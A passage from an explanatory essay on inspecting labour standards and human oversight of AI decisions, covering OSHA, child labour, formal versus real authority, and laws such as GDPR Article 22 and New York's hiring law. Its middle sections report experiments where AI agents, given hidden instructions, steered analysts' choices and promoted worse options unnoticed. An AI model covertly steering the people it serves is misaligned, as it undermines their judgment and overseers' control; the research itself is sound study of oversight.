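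Press releases had a larger effect in areas with strong local newspapers. Companies did not improve where unions were weak, probably because workers need some bargaining power to use bad publicity to press for safer conditions. Press releases also can't replace inspections, since OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector has found a serious violation.

### Injuries and hours that the records leave out

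OSHA has often chosen which workplaces to inspect by their reported injury rates. This penalises honest reporting, because a foundry that records every burn may be inspected while one that persuades its workers to keep quiet looks safe. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) reports that many of the firms OSHA selected this way were fully compliant, while it missed others whose low rates came from inaccurate reports. It also missed firms with dangerous conditions that had not yet seriously injured anyone.

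Unreported injuries are common. The AFL-CIO estimates that US private industry has between 5.0 million and 7.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. A union federation has an interest in a high figure, and the wide range shows how uncertain this one is. But OSHA is badly placed to correct the estimate. Government auditors found that the agency could not identify whether certain establishments had to report their injuries, so it could neither remind them to report nor penalise them for failing to do so.

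OSHA usually does not send an inspector even when an employer reports a severe injury. In 2025 it carried out 3,444 inspections in response to such reports and handled another 9,334 through rapid response investigations instead.

Underreporting also affects which employers OSHA can routinely inspect. Congress bars the agency from spending money on routine inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates, though it can still respond to complaints and serious accidents. If employers in one industry underreport injuries more than those in others, that industry's published rate may fall below the average, and its small firms would then be exempt from routine inspections.

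The experiments on inspection have the same weakness, since they relied on injury claims and similar records. An inspection might prompt a manager to record injuries more carefully, which would hide part of the improvement in safety. It might also prompt him to discourage workers from reporting injuries, which would make the workplace look safer than it was.

Employers can falsify records of working hours too, and a factory may keep two sets of books. Suppose a shirt factory employs 100 machinists. The register it shows to inspectors records 48 hours a week for each of them, while the one the owner uses to calculate wages records 62. The inspector will probably never see the second register, but she can compare the first with the factory's output. If a shirt takes half an hour to sew, 4,800 hours of work should yield 9,600 shirts. Delivery notes for 12,400 shirts that week would imply 6,200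 hours, or 62 for each machinist.

The owner can reply that his staff are unusually fast, or that he bought some of the shirts from another workshop. To rule out these explanations, the inspector has to time the sewing, interview the machinists away from their supervisor and trace the orders. She may not have the right to demand the delivery notes if labour law doesn't require the owner to keep them. When the register is false, it can take weeks to prove a breach that an accurate register would have shown in a minute.

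Accurate records also have limits. A tachograph can show that a lorry stood still for eleven hours overnight, but not that its driver slept, even though the main reason for limiting drivers' hours is to prevent tiredness.

### Children outside the factory

Nearly 138 million children aged 5 to 17 were in child labour in 2024, according to ILO and UNICEF's *Child Labour* (2025). Child labour includes work a child is too young to do and work likely to harm the child. About 54 million of these children were in hazardous work. The total number in child labour had fallen by more than 20 million since 2020.

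Only 13 per cent of these children worked in industry, which includes factories, mines and construction. Another 27 per cent were in services, such as small shops and domestic work in other people's homes, and 61 per cent were in agriculture, mostly on family subsistence farms and smallholdings. If inspectors found every child working in industry, they would still miss about seven in eight of these children. Farm work is less often hazardous than work in industry, but so many more children do it that agriculture accounts for 25 million of the 54 million in hazardous work.

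The ILO's Convention No. 81 covers labour inspection in industry and commerce, and its Convention No. 129, from 1969, covers agriculture. Under Convention No. 129, inspectors may not enter a farmer's private home without the farmer's consent or special authorisation. Every EU country has ratified Convention No. 81, but six, including Austria, Greece and Ireland, have not ratified No. 129. In the US, Congress bars OSHA from spending money on enforcing safety rules at farms with ten or fewer employees, unless they have a temporary labour camp. The chance of an OSHA visit to the exempt farms is zero, so under the deterrence formula a fine of any size would fail to deter violations there.

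Many children in child labour have no employer whom an inspector could penalise. In surveys from 16 countries, half of the children in child labour were producing things only for their own household, for instance by growing food, fetching water or collecting firewood. Fining a family whose child misses school to carry water would leave the family even poorer.

Most of what is known about these children comes from household surveys, which often miss trafficking, forced labour and commercial sexual exploitation, particularly when the child lives away from a normal household. Respondents may also have reasons to hide a child's work from an interviewer.

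Labour standards are therefore easiest to observe where there is a fixed workplace, an identifiable employer and an official with the right to enter. These conditions existed in Morristown but are missing for most of the world's working children. A large company's head office has all three, which makes it easier to inspect how the company uses AI. The difficulty there is that inspectors, once inside, detect only a small share of what they are looking for.

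### A proved breach and an overall rate

Investigators in Morristown established that particular children were working at one plant, but not how many other plants in Tennessee employ children. The ILO and UNICEF estimate gives a worldwide total but does not identify individual violations, so a court could not use it to fine anyone.

To estimate the overall breach rate from proved breaches, an inspectorate needs to know how it chose its workplaces and how much it missed. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 restaurants and find unpaid overtime in 300. If they went because staff had complained, the 30 per cent applies only to restaurants with complaints. If they drew the restaurants at random from a complete list, they can extend the result to the others, but 30 per cent is a minimum because inspectors miss some breaches. If they detect 60 per cent of the restaurants in breach, the true number among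 the 1,000 would be 300 ÷ 0.60, or 500, and if they detect 40 per cent, it would be 750.

If inspectors find more breaches this year than last, employers may be behaving worse, or inspectors may have become better at finding breaches or choosing where to look. Johnson faced a similar problem in the research on press releases, because violations are visible only at the workplaces that inspectors visit. If publicity changes which workplaces they visit, violations per visit can fall even though no employer has improved.

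An overall rate also depends on what counts as a breach. The ILO and UNICEF estimate that about 8 per cent of 5-to-14-year-olds are in child labour. The rate rises to 11 per cent if it includes children who do at least 21 hours of household chores a week, and girls are then slightly more likely than boys to be counted as in child labour.

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, since nobody has a list of the breaches that inspectors missed. An inspectorate could estimate it by sending a second, more thorough team to some of the same restaurants a few days later. If that team found unpaid overtime in 50 restaurants, and the first team had caught 30 of those, the first team's detection rate would be about 60 per cent. The true rate would be lower if some owners kept false records that fooled both teams.

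## When a human signs but the AI decides

A second team of inspectors can find unpaid overtime that the first team missed, because people worked those hours. At the retail chain's head office, a second team would see only the same forty approvals. Dismissal there is a reserved decision, which only a human may make. The chain has therefore broken the law if the AI system decided whom to dismiss, but inspectors cannot tell from the approvals whether it did.

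A person's approval does not show that they wanted what the document says. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), people asked an AI for a letter of cancellation. When the AI wrote that letter, 53 of 60 participants sent it. For another 60 participants, the AI wrote a letter of suspension instead, and 52 of them sent a letter. Someone counting the letters would have seen almost no difference between the groups, but only seven of the 52 were cancellations. The experimenters recorded what participants wanted only after the letters were sent, so nobody knows whether the other 45 overlooked the change or accepted it.

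### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before it arose with AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

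The model has a decider, who holds the formal authority, and an adviser. The two can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and some are bad enough that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly.

1. The decider studies the projects. With probability E she learns what all of them are worth, and otherwise she learns nothing.
2. The adviser also studies them, and succeeds with probability e.
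3. If the decider has succeeded, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. This happens in a share E of decisions.
4. If only the adviser has succeeded, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing. This happens in a share (1 − E)e of decisions, and in these he has the real authority.
5. If both have failed, they do nothing.

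The model also explains why a sensible decider might not study very hard. If her favourite project is worth B to her, the adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Before accounting for her own effort, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. She therefore gains (1 − αe)B on average for each extra decision she studies instead of leaving to the adviser. That gain shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or more closely aligned with her.

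Suppose the right decision on a file is worth $100 to a company, an AI system always has a recommendation (e = 1), and five minutes of a reviewer's time cost $3. If α is 0.90, reading a file gains the company $10 on average, so it pays to read. If a better system raises α to 0.99, reading gains only $1 on average and still costs $3, so the company loses $2 per file. Improving the AI therefore gives the company more reason to rubber-stamp its recommendations. The company may even be able to argue that reviewers do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that adding humans to an AI that outperformed them made the results worse.

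But the $100 is the company's gain. If the AI wrongly selects a cashier for dismissal, the company doesn't count her lost wages unless she sues or the law imposes a fine. Skipping the files can therefore make sense for the company even when it seriously harms some of the employees.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. Much of labour inspection is monitoring in this sense. A child operating a hoist is a breach no matter who sent the child there. But the list of forty employees may contain no name that an inspector could call wrong, and the breach would be in how the names were chosen.

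### A thousand files in one day

Simple arithmetic sometimes shows who must have really made the decisions. Suppose a benefits agency gives one official 1,000 applications a day, each with a recommendation from an AI system. She works 480 minutes a day and needs five minutes to study a file properly, so she can properly study at most 96 of them.

1. She can study 480 ÷ 5 = 96 files.
2. Her chance of being informed about any one file is therefore E = 96 ÷ 1,000 = 0.096.
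3. The AI always has a recommendation, so e = 1.
4. The AI's share of real authority is (1 − 0.096) × 1 = 0.904, or about 90 per cent.

The official signs all 1,000 decisions, but the AI makes 904 of them. This estimate overstates her influence because it assumes she takes no breaks and spends no time signing the files she has not read. The agency would need eleven officials to study every file.

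An inspector could work this out from the number of decisions and the number of staff, without asking the official what she was thinking. The agency would probably dispute the five-minute figure, because at 29 seconds a file she could look at all of them. But outsiders can investigate how long it takes to understand an application. Reviewers inside AI companies face the same pressure, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The volume of AI output forces them either to rubber-stamp it or to pass the review to more AI, though humans there still make the most consequential decisions.

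At five minutes each, the forty dismissal files would take three hours and twenty minutes, so the manager could have studied all of them in a morning. This calculation doesn't show whether the manager did, and that is still unknown.

### Where AI differs from the adviser in the model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser admits when he has learned nothing, because a blind guess could turn out badly for him too. A program that scores 400 job applicants may score all of them, including a driver whose foreign licence it cannot interpret. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand the case to a human unless its designers made it do so. In the calculation above, e = 1 therefore means only that a recommendation exists. An AI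 can have real authority over a file about which it has no useful information, which cannot happen in the model.

In the model, the boss also has a good reason to leave some decisions alone. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who gives up some control gets better proposals. Software that ranks employees by sales and absences performs the same calculation whether the manager overrules it every day or never. If a company stops checking the rankings, it saves the reviewer's time but gets no extra effort from the software.

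In the model, a decider who has studied the projects makes up her own mind, but real reviewers often study a case with the AI's answer already in front of them. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. If the benefits official reacts similarly, her decisions on some of the 96 files she studies will also follow the AI's judgment, and the figure of 90 per cent is too low.

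Her ability to judge a file may also decline. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when he would lose his ability to sense that a clause is missing. The article argues this without measurements of such lawyers, but five minutes of study is plausibly worth less from someone who no longer does the work.

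### Analysts with a biased assistant

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much an AI influences people who do spend time on a decision in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 data analysts to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was on its fellowship programme.

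The analysts spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand the service or end it. Along the way, they had to make four decisions with no clearly right answer. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another was whether to count only the farms that had joined the service or the cooperative's whole membership. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by 3 to 4 per cent, and each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points.

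For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had made no difference they would have done so about half the time, so the share of decisions that it settled is smaller than 86 per cent. Call that share d. In the remaining decisions, the analysts would still have matched the coin half the time by luck:

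d + (1 − d) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so d = 0.72

On this reasoning, the coin determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. Equivalently, the researchers report that an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative.

This comparison is reliable because the coin toss divided the analysts at random. Another eleven analysts worked without AI, but they chose to, and they were too few to show what the other 50 would have done without it.

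In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the experiment. In 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who did have an opinion switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other side.

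The agent's preference, set by the coin, had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It made a difference of 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But the four earlier coin flips alone were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service correctly, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent figure. Still, it suggests that an inspector who examined only the final decision could easily miss the AI's influence, because much of it came earlier, when the analysts were choosing what to measure.

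Interviews might not reveal it either, because an analyst could answer an inspector's questions honestly without mentioning the AI. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

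The researchers could not tell whether the analysts were convinced or just went along with the agent. The difference matters for a law on reserved decisions. Someone who hears the case for both options and finds one more convincing has made a decision in the ordinary sense, even if the better argument came from a machine. These analysts mostly heard one side, because the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might prefer the other option.

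The 86 per cent figure does not measure how often a manager would accept a bad dismissal. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no strong opinion lost nothing by agreeing. All 50 analysts were new to farming and worked on the same task with artificial data, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. People who know their field well would probably resist more, particularly if one option were clearly worse.

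When the researchers gave the agent no instruction, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, so the instruction to take sides is less artificial than it seems.

In another experiment, the AI promoted options that really were worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people receive AI advice on everyday matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. Between 76 and 87 per cent of the people advised this way still called the advisers helpful. The participants were not experts making decisions at work, but the result is another reason to doubt that people can reliably report how an AI has influenced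 them.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws are already meant to distinguish decisions a person made from decisions a person only signed. They depend on different facts, some of which are much easier to prove than others.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Wilson and colleagues think this wording probably leaves out most AI systems in use. This gives companies an incentive to put a human in the process and say little about what that person does. The World Economic Forum's article notes that regulators don't accept a token reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

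To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that no such person had considered the case. This is straightforward if the manager's screen has a button for approving a dismissal but none for rejecting it, because the manager then had no real power to overrule the system. It is also straightforward if the manager could not see the employees' files and so had nothing to weigh against the recommendation. But if the manager could reject the dismissal and see the files, the inspector still has to find out whether the manager considered the case.

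The EU's Court of Justice avoided part of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

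Statistics could show how strongly a bank relies on a score, even if nobody knows what its staff were thinking. Johnson studied OSHA's press releases by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff, and the same method would work here. If a bank with a cutoff of 500 points accepts 90 per cent of applicants with 501 points and 4 per cent of those with 499, the score is determining the outcome. The method needs many similar cases, which a bank has, but it would be nearly useless for forty dismissals.

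Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam over decisions that the companies' software had helped to make, including Uber's decisions to block drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the suspected fraud cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

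The important point for an inspector is that Uber had to supply the evidence, because the drivers could not have known what went on in its offices. Uber could have described its reviewers' training and what they examined, and its failure to do so counted against it. The Factories Act 1833 similarly left it to the mill owner to show that an older child without a certificate was old enough.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the regulations treat the technology as having replaced the human.

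An inspector could check the first condition by asking the manager to explain what a score of 62 means, and the third by reading the company's policy and looking at the software. The second is harder to check, but an inspector can sometimes prove a breach. If the company's system shows that the manager never opened 38 of the forty files, and the manager had no other source of information, then the manager did not analyse them. But a record that the manager opened all forty files would not prove compliance, because the manager may not have read them.

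Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, deals mainly with how companies build AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard or reverse an output. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A missing override function would be about as easy to prove as a missing machine guard. But a company could install a compliant system and let its managers approve everything without reading it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise the Act for assuming that oversight works and for not clearly defining what it requires. They write that companies include humans in some systems only "to check a box".

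The EDPS has proposed a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and design its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. A legislature could turn it into a rule that every decision following an AI recommendation counts as automated unless the organisation proves otherwise. Inspectors would then not need to prove what a manager was thinking, but the rule would also catch managers who had studied every file carefully and kept no evidence of it, just as the fixed working day caught women who had started at noon.

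### Advice from subordinates and consultants

Managers relied on other people's judgment long before AI. A chief executive closes a factory because a consultant recommended it, and a minister signs letters that officials drafted. Aghion and Tirole were writing only about humans when they described top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. If nobody objects to this, it may seem odd to object when the adviser is an AI.

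Before AI, people also failed to notice outside influences on their judgment. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. The analysts who left Claude out of their explanations behaved much like these agents.

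A signature was never good evidence that the signer had judged independently, but an AI adviser differs from a human one in ways that matter to an inspector.

One is capacity. Suppose the benefits official's adviser is a colleague who also needs five minutes a file. He too can study only 96 of the 1,000 applications, so e falls from 1 to 0.096, and his share of real authority is (1 − 0.096) × 0.096, or about 9 per cent. More than 800 of the files would go unstudied. To get an informed recommendation on all of them, the agency would have to employ about ten more people, who would cost money and sometimes disagree with each other. With an AI, the agency can hand over nearly all its decisions without hiring anybody.

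Those ten people would also be witnesses. Convention No. 81 lets an inspector question staff in private, and an assistant who chose the forty employees for dismissal can tell her how he did it and whether the manager ever asked him about it. The AI system may also give a fluent explanation if asked, but the inspector cannot easily tell whether it describes how the system chose the names.

Human advisers also vary more. If forty retail chains each hire their own consultant, the consultants' prejudices will differ and may partly cancel out. If all forty use the same AI model, a tendency to rate employees with long absences lower could affect the staff of every chain. The agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, which suggests how consistent such a tendency can be.

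None of this makes a human adviser's decisions better. A tired assistant may choose the forty names more carelessly than the software would, and a law meant only to prevent bad decisions should cover both. A law on reserved decisions has the narrower purpose of keeping those decisions with humans. If the assistant chose the names, a human made the decision, even if the manager signed the list without reading it. If the software chose them and the manager signed without reading, the chain broke the law. The manager did the same thing in both cases, so the inspector also has to find out where the list came from.

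## What firms and agencies declare and record about their use of AI

To find out where the list of forty employees came from, an inspector would probably start with what the retail chain has already disclosed about its software. The chain may have answered a survey, posted a notice on its website or reported to a regulator, and the software may have kept a log. Survey answers are the least reliable of these records, because nobody checks them and a manager who gets them wrong faces no penalty. Logs are the hardest to fake, but they still leave out a good deal.

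### What managers tell surveys

The OECD's 2025 figures on algorithmic management come from mid-level managers describing their own firms. The polling company Ipsos surveyed these managers between June and August 2024 about workplaces with 20 or more people, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026).

The survey covered 15 uses of software, from drawing up work schedules to ranking staff on a leaderboard, and a firm with any one of them counted as an adopter. Collecting data about workers counted even if nobody processed the data, so a program that only records when people arrive would qualify. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* notes that the tools are not necessarily AI and attributes the high overall adoption rates to its broad definition.

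Narrower questions in the same survey produce very different figures:

| Share of firms that use | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Any tool that evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Software that sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

A European employers' group could cite the 79 per cent as evidence that algorithmic management is normal, while a trade union could cite the 4 per cent as evidence that using software to punish workers is unusual. The OECD also puts sanctioning at 14 per cent across all six countries. That matches the simple average, (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6, but is not typical of any of the six.

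Stan writes that the OECD attributes the gap between the US and Europe to regulation. The OECD brief is more cautious and also mentions the attitudes of firms and workers, and consultation between them. Some of the gap may come from false answers. A German manager who suspects that such software is unlawful has a reason to deny that the firm uses it, and the survey had no way to detect a false denial.

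Even an accurate answer would not show how much a firm delegates to software. A firm would answer yes to using software that "sanctions poor performance" whether the program alerts a supervisor to a late cashier or cuts the cashier's shifts without telling anybody. More than three-quarters of US firms use at least ten of the 15 tools, while European firms typically use three to five, but these counts don't measure delegation either. A courier company with a single program that assigns every delivery round without anyone checking has delegated more than a bank with ten dashboards that its managers ignore.

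Among managers who use the tools, 27 per cent reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager who can't follow a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it. However, 60 per cent thought the tools had improved their own decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. Managers' sense of being in charge is weak evidence that they make the decisions, because the analysts who worked with Claude Code also tended to regard the recommendation as their own, even though a coin toss had settled most of the choices behind it.

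Outsiders can also estimate AI use by examining what firms write. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 2 per cent of rejection letters written by people and 10 per cent of those written by AI. If it appears in 6 per cent of this year's letters, AI probably wrote about half of them, because half of 2 plus half of 10 is 6. The estimate fails if people have picked up the phrase themselves, or if firms have told the AI to avoid it, and it is far more reliable for ten thousand letters than for one. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how many letters AI wrote, not how many decisions it made. A recruiter may interview a driver, turn him down and let an AI write the letter, while another company's software may reject his application unread and send a standard letter that a secretary wrote in 2015.

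### New York's hiring law

A public declaration is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it identifies who made it, and they can be punished under the law if it is false. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain hiring and promotion software to have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. They must publish the results on their websites and notify applicants that they use the software.

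New York City's AI hiring law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules take this to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law is unusual because its coverage depends on how far the employer delegates the decision to software, but employers judge this themselves.

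The haulage company with 400 applicants might choose among those it has interviewed by combining three marks. If the AI score counts for 34 per cent, the interview for 33 and references for 33, the law applies. If the company moves one percentage point from the AI score to the interview, the law no longer applies, although the company would hire almost exactly the same people. The company could also keep its official weights but have its recruiter follow the AI score in practice. The law would then apply, but nobody outside the company could tell.

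For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices in the autumn of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching its website, LinkedIn and Indeed. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

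It would be easy to conclude that only 5 per cent of employers obey the law, since 14 is about 5 per cent of 267. But the law only applies to employers who use the software in one of the three ways, and nobody knows how many do:

1. If 80 per cent of the 267 are covered, that is about 214 employers, and the 14 audits mean that roughly 7 per cent comply.
2. If 20 per cent are covered, that is about 53 employers, and 26 per cent comply.
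3. If only the 14 are covered, every one of them complies.

The calculation assumes that everyone who published an audit had to. That may not hold, because one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its software fell outside the law.

An employer with nothing on its website may have no such software. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or convinced that it isn't covered. It may have e-mailed the notice to applicants, which the law allows, or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Or it may have read its audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers wrote to the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law had led it to avoid using the software there, so it had nothing to post.

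The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators traditionally treat anything below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, hiring tools on the market would fall below it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

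Lawyers could well advise firms not to publish an unfavourable audit. Local Law 144 does not ban biased software, but such an audit could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year of one violation. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent the better tools, although the study could not prove this.

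An audit also does not measure how much a tool decides. A program with an impact ratio of 1 could be choosing every new employee by itself.

The old rule on working hours required every industrial employer to post them. Every factory has working hours, so failing to post them was always a breach. New York could similarly require all employers above a certain size to declare whether they use covered software and what weight they give each criterion. An employer who declared nothing would then be in breach, and one who wrongly said "no" would have made a false statement that an inspector could check. Such a rule would burden thousands of employers who have nothing to declare, which is presumably one reason the city left employers to judge for themselves whether they use covered software.

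### What the city's inspectors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. This works poorly for hiring software, because a rejected driver rarely knows that the employer used it. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, reports no known complaints.

People who did want to complain had trouble reaching the department. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

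The Comptroller's auditors also repeated some of the department's work. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department had detected about 6 per cent of the problems, or less if the auditors also missed some. The audits were on public websites, so reviewers could read them for as long as they liked. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

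It has agreed to most of the recommendations. Its most useful commitment for detecting delegation is to interview employers and have them demonstrate their software where appropriate. An employer who demonstrates the software has to show whether a recruiter can see the application and overrule the score, which no published audit reveals.

### Lists that agencies compile about themselves

Public agencies could be easier to check than firms, since governments can order them to list their AI systems. The US federal government, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and New York City all publish such lists. But New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, a practice the State Comptroller addressed in a 2026 report (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools.

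A record number of entries on the list could mean that agencies bought more AI or that they reported what they already had more thoroughly. The surge in declared overtime in Greece is ambiguous in the same way. An entry is good evidence that an agency has the tool, because agencies have little reason to invent one, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that an agency doesn't have it.

An auditor could test how complete the list is by comparing it with records that the agency keeps for another purpose, such as invoices. If a housing agency paid three software companies for tools that rank applicants, but its list names only one, the agency has to explain why the other two are missing. A labour inspector can check a shirt factory's register against its delivery notes in the same way. The comparison would not reveal a free chatbot that an official uses without telling anyone, because there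 would be no invoice.

The comparison also depends on the auditor's right to see the invoices. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which studies laws on the most advanced AI, describes a circular problem with AI systems that companies use only internally. Regulators need information to oversee these systems, but without oversight they could not compel companies to provide it. One proposed US law, for example, would let officials demand code and data from a company, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

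### Naming whoever decided a trade

Financial regulators in Europe already ask firms whether a person or an algorithm made a decision, as labour inspectors would like to ask the retail chain. Since January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) has required investment firms in the EU to report this for the decisions behind their trades. Its stated reason is that either a person or an algorithm "may be responsible for market abuse", such as manipulating a price.

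Suppose a pension fund lets an investment firm in Frankfurt choose its investments. Anna Weber, a portfolio manager there, decides to buy 10,000 shares in a carmaker for the fund. A program then chooses the exchange and the timing. The firm's report on the trade contains dozens of numbered fields, and these five identify who did what:

| Field | What it identifies | Entry in this example |
|---|---|---|
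| 4 | The firm that carried out the trade | The investment firm's code |
| 7 | The buyer | The pension fund's code |
| 12 | Who decided on the buyer's behalf | The investment firm's code again |
| 57 | The person or algorithm that made the investment decision | DE19850314ANNA#WEBER |
| 59 | The person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out | ROUTER07 |

Weber's code combines her nationality, her date of birth and the first five letters of each name, with a # added because "Anna" has only four. The firm makes up the program's identifier, which must be unique to that set of code or trading strategy and can't be reused later for another. The European Commission (2017) specifies that Field 12 names only the firm, even when an individual there made the choice, so it would not help an inspector much. Fields 57 and 59 record who or what was responsible within the firm.

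If a program had picked the carmaker's shares without Weber, field 57 would contain the program's identification code. The case is again harder if an AI recommends the shares and Weber approves them with a click. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in carrying out a trade, Article 9 requires the firm to name the one primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. Article 8 has a similar rule for several people who make an investment decision together, but none for a person and an algorithm that do so. The European Commission's newer *RTS on record keeping* (2025), which sets technical standards for the records that firms trading crypto-assets must keep, covers that combination in its own Article 8.

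Letting firms set the criteria weakens the record. A firm could decide that whoever presses the approval button is primarily responsible. Field 57 would then contain Weber's name for every purchase, even if she had not rejected a recommendation in two years, so it would be poor evidence that she had real authority as well as formal authority.

Still, the criteria have to exist before the trade, so after a scandal a firm can't easily shift the blame from a senior trader to a program, or from a program to a junior trader. An investigator can read the criteria and judge whether they make sense, and she can use the name in field 57 to decide whom to question first.

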